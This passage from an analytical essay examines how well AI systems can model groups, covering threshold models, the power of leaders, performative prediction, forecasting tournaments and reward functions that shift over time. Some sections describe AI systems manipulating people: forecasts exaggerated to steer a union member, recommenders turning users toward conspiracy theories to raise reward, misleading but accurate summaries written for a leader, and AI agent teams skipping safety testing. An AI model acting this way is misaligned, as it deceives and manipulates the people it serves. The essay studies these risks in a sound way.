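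But an arrangement can be stable and still be unfair. The ballot keeps the peace among the members, but the cleaners have no vote. Leibo and colleagues accept that some of these arrangements rest on coercion, and that people still contest even the procedural norms that protect pluralism. Answering "How can we live together?" therefore doesn't settle on whose terms we should do so, which is Gabriel's normative question again.

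Conventions also work only while enough people follow them. If the challenger persuades her supporters that the general secretary has rigged the ballot, the assistant will no longer be able to use the rulebook to predict what the union will do, and will have to understand the people instead.

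## Leaders, sudden change and predictions that people react to

A union's members can follow the rulebook for decades and then abandon it within a week. The second half of premise 2, that groups change and that leaders steer them, is partly about sudden changes like this. If a group can change suddenly for reasons that hardly show in its individual members, an AI could know those members very well and still not predict the change.

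### Two nearly identical crowds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this could happen in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He considered choices between two options, such as walking out and staying at work, where the advantages and drawbacks of each depend on how many others choose it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must walk out before she will. Someone with a threshold of 0 goes first, and someone with a threshold of 30 waits until 30 others have gone.

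His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 walks out, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to follow, and then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have left. If one person's threshold is raised from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, only the first person walks out, because each of the others needs to see at least two people leave first.

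In general, if *F(r)* is the number of people with a threshold of *r* or less, a walkout of *r* people grows to *F(r)*, and it stops growing when

$$r=F(r)$$

In the first crowd this is true only at 100, but in the second it is also true at 1, so the walkout stops there.

The average threshold is 49.50 in the first workforce and 49.51 in the second, so a survey would find almost no difference. Someone who saw only the outcomes would probably think the first workforce was militant and the second content. To predict which workforce would walk out, an AI would have to know one particular person's threshold exactly.

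But the example depends on people sticking rigidly to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make a group less sensitive to such details, and therefore more predictable. In the second crowd, if anyone else walks out on impulse, two people are outside, so anyone with a threshold of 2 joins them and the rest follow. Somebody probably will walk out eventually, so both crowds end up outside, though it would still be hard to predict when.

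### Preferences that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran added that people often conceal what they want, which he called preference falsification. A member who would like to reject the pay offer may say she supports it because everyone on her ward seems to. Her threshold then depends on how strongly she objects and how much she fears saying so. Since her colleagues may be hiding the same objection, even the members can't tell how close they are to a revolt. Kuran used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone but seemed inevitable afterwards.

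An AI that had read everything the members wrote in public would be as surprised as anyone else. An assistant that members talk to in private might do better because, as in a secret ballot, they could express their views without other people knowing. But members who suspected that it reported to head office would hide their views from it too.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Real revolutions happen only once, so nobody can rerun one to see whether it would turn out differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem by running several histories of an artificial music market at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the band and song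 names, while others could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and showed participants only the counts from their own world.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose without seeing the download counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each person. Both effects were larger in the second, which showed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but "any other result was possible".

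Salganik and colleagues concluded that there are limits to how well anyone can predict such outcomes, however much they know about the songs or the listeners. Researchers at the MIT Media Laboratory later analysed the same data and were less pessimistic. According to MIT News, they found a measure of quality that was consistent across all the worlds, and they thought the site's layout might explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence did. The layout explanation is plausible for the second experiment, where the popular songs were the easiest to find, but less convincing for the first, where the layout favoured no song and the worlds still diverged.

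A perfect model of every listener's taste would therefore give an AI only the odds of each outcome. But an AI that served these listeners could look at the download counts. Finding out what a group wants now is usually much easier than predicting what it will want next month, and an assistant that can wait, ask and change course mostly needs to know what the group wants now. It needs forecasts for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as signing a three-year pay agreement.

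### What happens when a leader dies

Historians have long disagreed about whether leaders cause events. Tolstoy thought that so-called great men had almost no influence over them, while Thomas Carlyle thought that a few individuals largely determined history. The sociologist Max Weber took a middle position, that leaders can matter a good deal where bureaucracy and tradition don't constrain them.

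These views are hard to test by comparing countries before and after a change of leader, because the state of the country affects who stays in power. For example, voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because such deaths have little to do with the economy. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 105 national leaders who died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated and had enough data to study 57 of the others. For each one, they compared economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after.

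Growth changed more around these deaths than it usually did in the same countries. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, a very large effect. In Mozambique, one of their most dramatic cases, income fell by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after his death.

The effect came from autocracies. The economists detected no change in growth when democratic leaders died. The effect was strongest where autocrats had no political parties or legislature to restrain them, much as Weber would have expected. The same economists later studied assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004, and found that successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy (Kellogg School of Management, 2008). So a single leader may hold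 a country's institutions in place as well as its policies.

Knowing that leaders matter doesn't make it possible to predict what a new one will do. An autocrat's death was a reason to expect growth to change, but across all 57 deaths growth was about as likely to improve as to get worse, and neither the leader's age nor his time in office helped to predict which.

This is good evidence that leaders steer some groups, although it concerns economic growth rather than what citizens value. It also suggests that premise 2 is too strong as a claim about groups in general. The general secretary of our union is constrained by an executive, a rulebook and a ballot, so she is closer to a democratic leader than to Machel. An assistant can learn from the rulebook roughly how much her wishes will determine what the union does. It would have much more reason to study her personality if she could ignore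 the executive.

### Following a leader and serving one

Leaders can change what a group does without changing what anyone in it wants. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. A leader can create one by naming a time and a place. In Granovetter's second crowd, where one person stood outside alone, a leader who persuaded one more person to walk out would bring out the other 98.

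This makes leaders important, but it can also make a group easier to predict. If the members will do whatever the challenger recommends, the assistant needs a good model of the challenger and only a rough one of everyone else. Prediction is harder when two leaders compete and members are trying to guess which of them the others will follow.

A leader is also an agent in the economist's sense, someone who acts on behalf of others but has aims of her own. The general secretary may want a settlement before the election because it would help her win. If the assistant models her perfectly and does what she wants, it might write a summary of the offer that is accurate in every line but makes rejection look hopeless. It would then be aligned with the general secretary but not with the union.

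Better theory of mind would make this problem worse, because the assistant could better judge which members would give way and what would persuade them. It could also weaken the restraints on leaders that matter so much in Jones and Olken's results. At present, a general secretary who wants to mislead the members needs press officers and organisers to help her, and some of them might refuse. If an obedient AI can do their work, she no longer needs their consent. Preventing this means deciding whom the assistant answers to and what it should refuse to do.

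### Teams of AI agents

Two studies from late 2026 tested what leaders do for groups made up only of AI agents. These groups are much simpler than a union, but researchers can run them hundreds of times and add or remove a leader.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. In one task, each had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was required to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had put first.

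Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Greater capability didn't always mean a wider gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

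Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but much less of the difference in the news task.

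Telling every programmer agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having the agents review one another's work. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anything in the program, worked well for three of the five models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have both a safety lead and a written safety specification from the manager.

The agents in that study shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and made the agents share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users, in 77 scenarios. When agents shared a computing budget and could message one another, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64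 per cent for the coordinator. Larger teams did worse, partly because many of their agents never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at all fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

Here too, teams of Claude agents with a lead did better than leaderless teams at every size. When the researchers told the lead to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight even beat the coordinator. But a lead made almost no difference when the agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip. The problem was that agents often completed the order before reading one another's messages, and a rule that prevented this made most of the failed attempts succeed.

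In another scenario, agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. A lead who announced the order of priority raised the team's results above the coordinator's. Agents running on Opus 5 did about as well without a lead once they all knew the order. Similarly, national leaders matter less when institutions already settle what those leaders would otherwise decide.

A group may need such a rule even when its members are identical and well informed. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services, A and B. All nine learned that A had started working again. Eight of them could have completed their jobs if the group had split between the services, but the agents had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. They all sensibly chose A, and B went unused. No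 agent had misunderstood anything, but they had no rule for deciding which of them should use B.

These studies provide little evidence about how human leaders steer human groups. The agents had no careers to protect or private views to conceal, and their "leaders" were given authority in the instructions, without having to win an election or give a speech. The results support the part of premise 2 that treats groups as more than collections of individuals, since the same model behaved differently alone and in a team. They give less support to premise 3, that modelling groups is harder than solving formal problems. The remedies that worked were mostly clear responsibilities and simple rules, which the researchers could supply without any new method for modelling minds.

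### Forecasts that change the turnout

Songs and sepsis patients don't react to what anyone predicts about them, but union members do. A reflexive prediction changes what people do once they learn of it, or once others treat them according to it. Suppose the assistant publishes a forecast of the turnout in the leadership election. Members who expect a high turnout may decide that their own votes aren't needed, so that

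$$\text{turnout}=0.8-0.5\times\text{forecast}$$

If the assistant forecasts 80 per cent, only 40 per cent vote. Suppose it then uses each result as its forecast for the next ballot, and members keep reacting in the same way. When it forecasts 40 per cent, 60 per cent vote, and when it forecasts 60, 50 per cent vote. The next two turnouts are 55 and 52.5 per cent. Each error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction. The forecasts settle where forecast and turnout are equal, at 0.8/1.5, or about 53 per cent.

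If members react more strongly, so that the slope is −1.2 instead of −0.5, an accurate forecast still exists at 0.8/2.2, or about 36 per cent, but the assistant won't reach it by using each turnout as its next forecast. If it starts with a forecast of 40 per cent, the turnouts are 32, 41.6, 30.1 and 43.9 per cent, and each error is 1.2 times as large as the last. Eventually the formula gives a negative turnout. Since turnout can't fall below zero, it alternates between zero and 80 per cent from then on.

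A forecaster who knew the formula could publish 36 per cent and be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) by proving that a correct public prediction can exist even when people react to it, and Herbert Simon published a similar result the same year. The reasoning is short for a single number like turnout. Turnout can't be lower than a forecast of zero or higher than a forecast of 100 per cent, so if it changes smoothly with the forecast, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

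The proof fails if people react abruptly. Suppose that every member votes when the forecast is 50 per cent or lower and that nobody votes when it is higher. Then every possible forecast is wrong. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that a statistically correct prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

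Computer scientists now study this subject under the name of performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges a borrower to be risky and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

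Here *θ* stands for the model's settings, *D(θ)* for how people behave when that model is in use, and *ℓ* for the model's error on an outcome *z*. Companies usually retrain a model on new data when its predictions go wrong. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people react weakly enough and the error measure is well behaved, and that otherwise the model may never settle. With squared error, the reaction is weak enough if moving the forecast by one point moves the outcome by less than one point, so a slope of −0.5 is weak enough but a slope of −1.2 isn't.

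Later work removed the condition by letting the forecaster randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that are right on average, however people react to them. In the union where everyone reacts abruptly, the assistant could toss a coin before each ballot to choose between publishing a forecast of 50 per cent and one of 51 per cent. Half the time everyone would vote and half the time nobody would, so the average turnout would be 50 per cent, very close to the average forecast. But the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide how many chairs to put out. Perdomo himself makes this criticism, noting that predictions can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

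### When accuracy isn't enough

For some groups, more than one forecast would be accurate. Suppose people in Granovetter's second crowd decided whether to walk out by looking at the assistant's forecast instead of at how many had already gone. One person would leave if it forecast one, and all 100 would leave if it forecast 100, so both forecasts would be correct. To choose between them, the assistant would need to know whether the walkout was a good idea, and a better model of the crowd's thresholds wouldn't help with that.

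An AI that tries only to be accurate may also have a reason to exaggerate. Take a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which the assistant tells a member how likely she is to accept the pay offer and its forecast nudges her:

$$\text{chance of accepting}=0.7+0.2\times(\text{forecast}-0.5)$$

The honest forecast is 75 per cent, because the formula gives her a 75 per cent chance of accepting when the assistant forecasts that figure. The average squared error is then 0.1875. If the assistant says 83 per cent instead, her chance of accepting rises only to about 77 per cent, so the forecast is too high, but its average squared error falls to 0.183. The higher forecast makes her choice closer to certain and so easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. Training that rewarded the assistant for low error would therefore reward it for pushing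 her towards accepting.

Alignment researchers have looked for ways to remove this incentive. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyse a change to training that makes the system treat the outcome as unaffected by its own forecast. In the example, the assistant would then return to 75 per cent. This makes its forecasts honest, but where a crowd's reaction could make either of two forecasts accurate, the system might still settle on either.

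### Systems that change what people want

So far the members have changed only what they did. An AI can also change what they want, which is harder to deal with because alignment usually aims at what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model in which a person's reward function can change over time and the AI's actions can influence that change.

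In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first round at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later round at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the system would get by leaving him alone. If each round counts as Bob scores it at the time, the best policy is to convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. They also prove a more general result for permanent changes. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

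A union has the same problem if its assistant learns from how satisfied members are with their pay settlement. The assistant could help win them a better offer, or it could spend the months before the settlement persuading them to expect very little. The second might be easier, and the satisfaction scores could be just as high.

The obvious response, judging the system by the person's original preferences, can trap him in them. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Judging by original preferences can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. A system judged by that ambition would push him into the life and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues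 compare eight possible objectives and find a serious fault in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system makes her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence pays if she approves of it afterwards |
| The person at the start | It holds her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have become without the system | It can't help her do better than that, and may still push her in ways she comes to dislike |
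| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how she changes | It often can't do anything |
| The person now, ignoring the future | It offers clickbait, and plans badly |
| One version of the person that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version she could become, all of whom must prefer the system's actions to inaction | They often agree on nothing, so it does nothing |

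Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training from human feedback is closest to the second row, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Their examples are small and the results depend on the numbers they chose, so they show what training can reward but not how often it does. Still, the system in the example has an exact model of what Bob wants now and what he would want later, so the difficulty doesn't come from poor modelling.

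The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers could describe a teacher whose pupil hates music at first and later loves it. The same problem arises with leaders. If the challenger's speech on Thursday turns members against the offer, she may have manipulated them or given them good reasons. An assistant that wants to serve the members has to decide whether to count their opinions from Wednesday or from Friday, and it can't decide this by measuring either more accurately. The rulebook gives a practical answer by fixing the date of the ballot, but a fixed date doesn't establish whether the campaign was fair.

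### Whether alignment can ever be finished

Some people conclude that nobody will ever solve alignment in the way that mathematicians solve a problem. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares alignment to marriage, parenting and relations between countries, which it describes as "conditions that are managed, maintained, and negotiated on an ongoing basis". An AI that suits its users perfectly this year might not suit them in twenty years, because they will have changed.

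A commenter replied that an automated system that was generally good at managing, maintaining and negotiating would itself be a solution. A thermostat solves the problem of keeping a room warm even though the weather keeps changing. On this view, researchers need a procedure that follows people's values as they change, and they might well find it once and for all.

Recent mathematics gives the reply some support. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) studied "no-regret" methods, which keep updating a model so that, over time, its average error is no worse than that of the best single fixed model in hindsight. They proved that choosing at random among the models such a method produces gives a mixture that is close to stable, and closer the longer the method has run. This holds however people react to the forecasts, even if they react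 abruptly. In that sense, a fixed procedure can handle people's continuing responses without a theory of why they respond.

The guarantee has limits for a union. The method may need a great many rounds, but the union holds only a few ballots a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses this by looking for stable mixtures that need far fewer new models. The basic result also assumes that people react to the same forecast the same way each time. Farina and Perdomo extend it to cases where reactions depend on earlier forecasts, but a new leader could change how members react for reasons unrelated to forecasts.

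A more serious problem is that a stable result needn't be a good one. A recommender that has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist and now gives him what he asks for is stable in a sense, and asking him again would only confirm the result. Unlike a thermostat, an AI system may be able to change what people prefer. The reply therefore counters the claim that a moving target can't be followed, but not the worry that the system will move the target itself. To address that worry, the procedure would have to distinguish changes that people would accept as their own from changes that the system had induced to make its own task easier, and Carroll and colleagues found no formula that does this acceptably in every case.

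They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually do an acceptable job of helping friends and children whose wishes change, without any such formula. An assistant could take similar precautions. It could tell members when it is trying to persuade them, let people outside its control check how members' opinions have shifted, and leave the campaigning to the candidates. The union would have to maintain these arrangements for as long as it used the assistant, but ongoing maintenance isn't necessarily very difficult. Engineers have to inspect and repaint a steel bridge for as long as it stands, and designing it may still have been the hardest part.

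## Whether people are harder to model than mathematics and physics

Premise 3 is that modelling groups and their leaders is harder than solving formal problems. A problem can be hard in several ways, and mathematics, physics and social science rank differently on each. The premise sounds plausible if "harder" means harder to predict, since astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead, while nobody at the union knows who will be general secretary next month.

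### Predicting, stating and checking

It is hard to predict whether the union's members will accept the offer in next month's ballot, but the question is clear and anyone can check the answer once the votes are in. Working out what the union wants is hard for different reasons. Nobody has stated exactly what would count as an answer, and if the assistant got it wrong, its users might never find out.

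| | Mathematics | Physics | People and groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what will happen | Seldom the task | Excellent for eclipses, poor for turbulence | Good for common reactions, poor for individual lives |
| Stating the question exactly | Usually easy | Usually easy | Easy for a ballot result, hard for what a group wants |
| Checking an answer | By rule | By measurement, sometimes at great expense | By counting votes, or by no agreed method |

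Mathematicians' difficulty is finding proofs, which can take a very long time. They seldom have to predict anything. Some formal problems, such as checking every possible AI system for a given alignment property, have no general solution, so premise 3 is plausible only for the formal problems that researchers solve.

Some questions about people are also formal in the sense used here, because a rule can check the answers once the result is known. Between 2011 and 2015, American intelligence agencies paid university groups to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the organisers scored the forecasts by the Brier rule, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster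 who gave the pay offer an 80 per cent chance of acceptance would score 0.04 if members accepted it and 0.64 if they rejected it.

### Predicting the lives of teenagers

Matthew Salganik, who helped run the music-market experiment, later helped organise a much larger test of prediction, the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). It drew on a long-running study that had followed families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave participants 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits up to the child's ninth year.

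For half the families, participants also received six outcomes from when the child was 15. These were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted or had suffered material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families. The organisers scored them by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

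Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome for family *i*, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted outcome, and *ȳ* is the average among the families whose outcomes participants could see. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting *ȳ* for every family scores 0.

Teams submitted 160 valid entries, many using machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists best scores that include 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job. The score for grades means that using thousands of facts about a child's first nine years reduced the typical error to √0.81, or 90 per cent, of the error from guessing the average for everyone.

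The best entries only slightly outperformed a simple formula with four inputs: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The entries' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Using a different method made little difference, and all the entries predicted poorly for the same few families.

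The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A formula using a single earlier fact typically scored only 0.01 lower than the chosen model.

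A few outcomes were much easier to predict, and they included both physical traits and social facts. The models scored 0.62 for the teenager's height, 0.58 for skin colour, 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other parent, and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes all seem to change slowly. Most of the success with height came from knowing the child's sex and height at age nine.

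### Why the predictions failed

In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. Many of these families had children who had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, went to school online. He usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him, but during the term the prediction covered he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he got 1.75. His mother found out and moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

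Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

*X* is the model's data about a child, *Y* is the child's outcome and *f̂(X)* is the prediction. The first term on the right, irreducible error, measures how much outcomes differ among children who look identical in the data. No method of learning can remove it. The second term, learning error, measures the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such children. Better methods or more examples can shrink it.

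"Irreducible" here means irreducible given those data. Nobody could have known when Charles was nine that he would move to the basement at 15, but a tutor who spoke to him that term could have quickly found out. The union's assistant is more like the tutor, and it can also update its forecast during the campaign instead of making it six years in advance. The Challenge therefore makes the assistant's job look harder than it is.

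The Challenge had data on only a few thousand families, and larger datasets might have helped. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this in the Netherlands, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some used government records on about six million people. Others used a survey that asked about opinions and plans as well as circumstances, but outcomes were known for only 1,382 of the people in it.

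The score, F1, combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. The best model using the government records scored 0.59, and the best using the survey scored 0.76. Part of that gap arose because more people in the survey had children, but the survey model still did at least as well after the researchers adjusted for this. With the government records, using more than about 100,000 people hardly helped. A language model trained on life histories written out as text scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method based on decision trees.

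In the survey, a formula that used only people's stated plans to have children scored 0.64, while one that used facts such as their age, education and existing children scored 0.25. When the researchers removed the plans from two of the survey models, the scores fell substantially, so the other answers couldn't make up for them. This suggests that an assistant that can ask people about their plans may predict what they will do better than one that has only their records.

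Sivak and colleagues also simulated how luck affects conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. They estimated that even a model with perfect information about people's plans would score 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. This uncertainty is biological, so better theory of mind would not remove it. The best model scored well below that range. Missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner, could explain the gap.

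These studies make it hard to believe that anyone will soon predict individual lives accurately. They are weaker evidence for premise 3, because predicting what will happen to people is different from knowing what they value. For example, the models could hardly predict whether a parent would lose a job, but we know without a model that most parents want to keep their jobs.

### Forecasting a society

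Premise 3 is mainly about groups, and the most direct evidence about groups comes from two forecasting tournaments for social scientists. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports both. Teams predicted monthly changes in American society, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams made forecasts for the year beginning in May 2020, and in the second, 120 teams made forecasts for the last six months of the same period.

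The researchers compared the teams with three simple methods: using the historical average, continuing the trend in a straight line, and assuming that each month would differ from the last by a random amount typical of the past. In the first tournament, the social scientists beat all three on only one of 12 measures. They did no better overall than 802 members of the public, though they were clearly better at forecasting life satisfaction. In the second, after seeing data from the start of the pandemic, they beat all three methods on five measures, but for political polarisation, continuing the trend in a straight line gave about half their error.

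About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and they did worse than the teams that modelled the past data. Simple models did better than complicated ones, and teams with a member who had published on the topic were also more accurate. So part of the failure came from how the teams worked. The pandemic also made the year unusually hard to predict. Forecasts for the first six months were worse than those for the next six, when many measures had started to return to normal.

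Party support was among the hardest things to forecast, even though it had some of the best data, from reputable national polls. Bias was among the easiest, even though the data on it came from volunteers on a website. Difficulty in measuring people therefore doesn't explain why some parts of society are harder to forecast than others.

### Judging a field by its easiest success

Eclipses are an unfair standard for physics, because they are among its best predictions. Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Gabe Orona Avakian built a small model around this point, which *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, a LessWrong post based on their paper, explains. Each prediction task has a difficulty, a field is a collection of tasks, and people judge the field by the easiest one:

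$$H(D)=\min_{t\in D}H(t)$$

Here *D* is the field and *H(t)* is the difficulty of task *t*. Suppose that difficulties are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all of a field's *n* tasks are harder than *x* is (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the expected difficulty of the easiest is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,dx=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

If researchers can try nine tasks in one field and 99 in another, the easiest task will have a difficulty of 0.1 on average in the first field and 0.01 in the second. The second field looks ten times easier, although a typical task is equally hard in both.

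The researchers propose two reasons why this could make the human sciences look harder, one of which they call "rigid demands". A physicist who can't predict where each particle of a gas will go can study its pressure and temperature instead, and find a simple law. But if the government asks a researcher whether a school programme raises pupils' later earnings, she can't switch to an easier question. Her field has fewer tasks to choose from, so its best result will probably be less impressive.

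The other is "fruit in the hand", meaning that people can already solve the easy problems about each other, thanks to evolution and upbringing. For example, we can predict very accurately that if someone in a room of quietly working philosophers screams and throws a glass at the wall, everyone will look up, but nobody would publish that prediction. With the easiest task removed, the easiest one left has an expected difficulty of 2/(*n* + 1) in the example above. A field with nine tasks would then appear twice as hard, at 0.2 instead of 0.1.

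Herrmann and colleagues don't think these two effects explain much of the variation between fields. They give about a 50 per cent chance that the effects together explain more than 1 per cent of it, and a chance well below 1 per cent that they explain more than half. They expect the tasks themselves to differ in difficulty.

One commenter objected that evolution also gave us an intuitive physics. We can judge roughly where a thrown rock will land, so physics should have lost its easy successes too. Another pointed out that physicists set out to explain how the stars and planets move and succeeded, then explained heat, electricity and the inside of the atom, without swapping these questions for easier ones. Herrmann and colleagues replied that we remember the questions physicists answered and forget the many they abandoned. They added that some physical questions remain out of reach, such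 as where a single atom will move next and what a chaotic system will do in the long run. But they accepted that their hypotheses explain only a modest part of the difference.

The objection about physics seems right about the history. The model is still a useful warning against comparing one field's best results with another's typical problems, as people do when they compare predicting eclipses with predicting elections. Rigid demands also apply fully to the union's assistant. If members need to know whether a strike would work, the assistant can't instead answer a neater question about strikes in general.

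### Soft subjects and hard ones

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has pointed out that we call sociology and psychology soft, and often think of them as easy, even though they deal with some of the most complicated things we know of. The "hard" subjects deal with much simpler things, such as numbers and rocks.

She considers the explanation that the soft subjects are too difficult. If nobody can get far in them, the subjects never build up the advanced theory that makes physics hard to learn, and talented people go where they can make progress. She isn't sure of this. Researchers do make progress in the soft sciences, and the detailed prediction of turbulence, a problem in physics, would be a better example of a subject too hopeless for talent to show. Another possibility is that people feel they already understand one another, so the questions look simple. Either way, how hard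 a subject is to study at university is little evidence of how hard its questions are.

*Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, lists 20 features that make the human mind hard to study scientifically, a list he said he had thought of in ten minutes. Some make it hard to state the question. For example, behaviour doesn't come in ready-made units, so a psychologist has to decide whether a member who shouts at a meeting and then votes for the offer has done one thing or two. Others make behaviour hard to predict. A parent's offhand remark can change a child's life without anyone recording it, and how a person treats others changes how those others treat them.

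Many of these features also occur outside psychology. Meehl distinguished systems where small differences cancel out from systems where they grow, an idea he borrowed from the chemist Irving Langmuir. A slight difference can decide whether a rock balanced on a slope buries a village or does no harm. Granovetter's two crowds, which differ by one person's threshold, are another example of the second kind. Meehl said that both kinds occur in every science, but thought the second was more common in the behavioural sciences.

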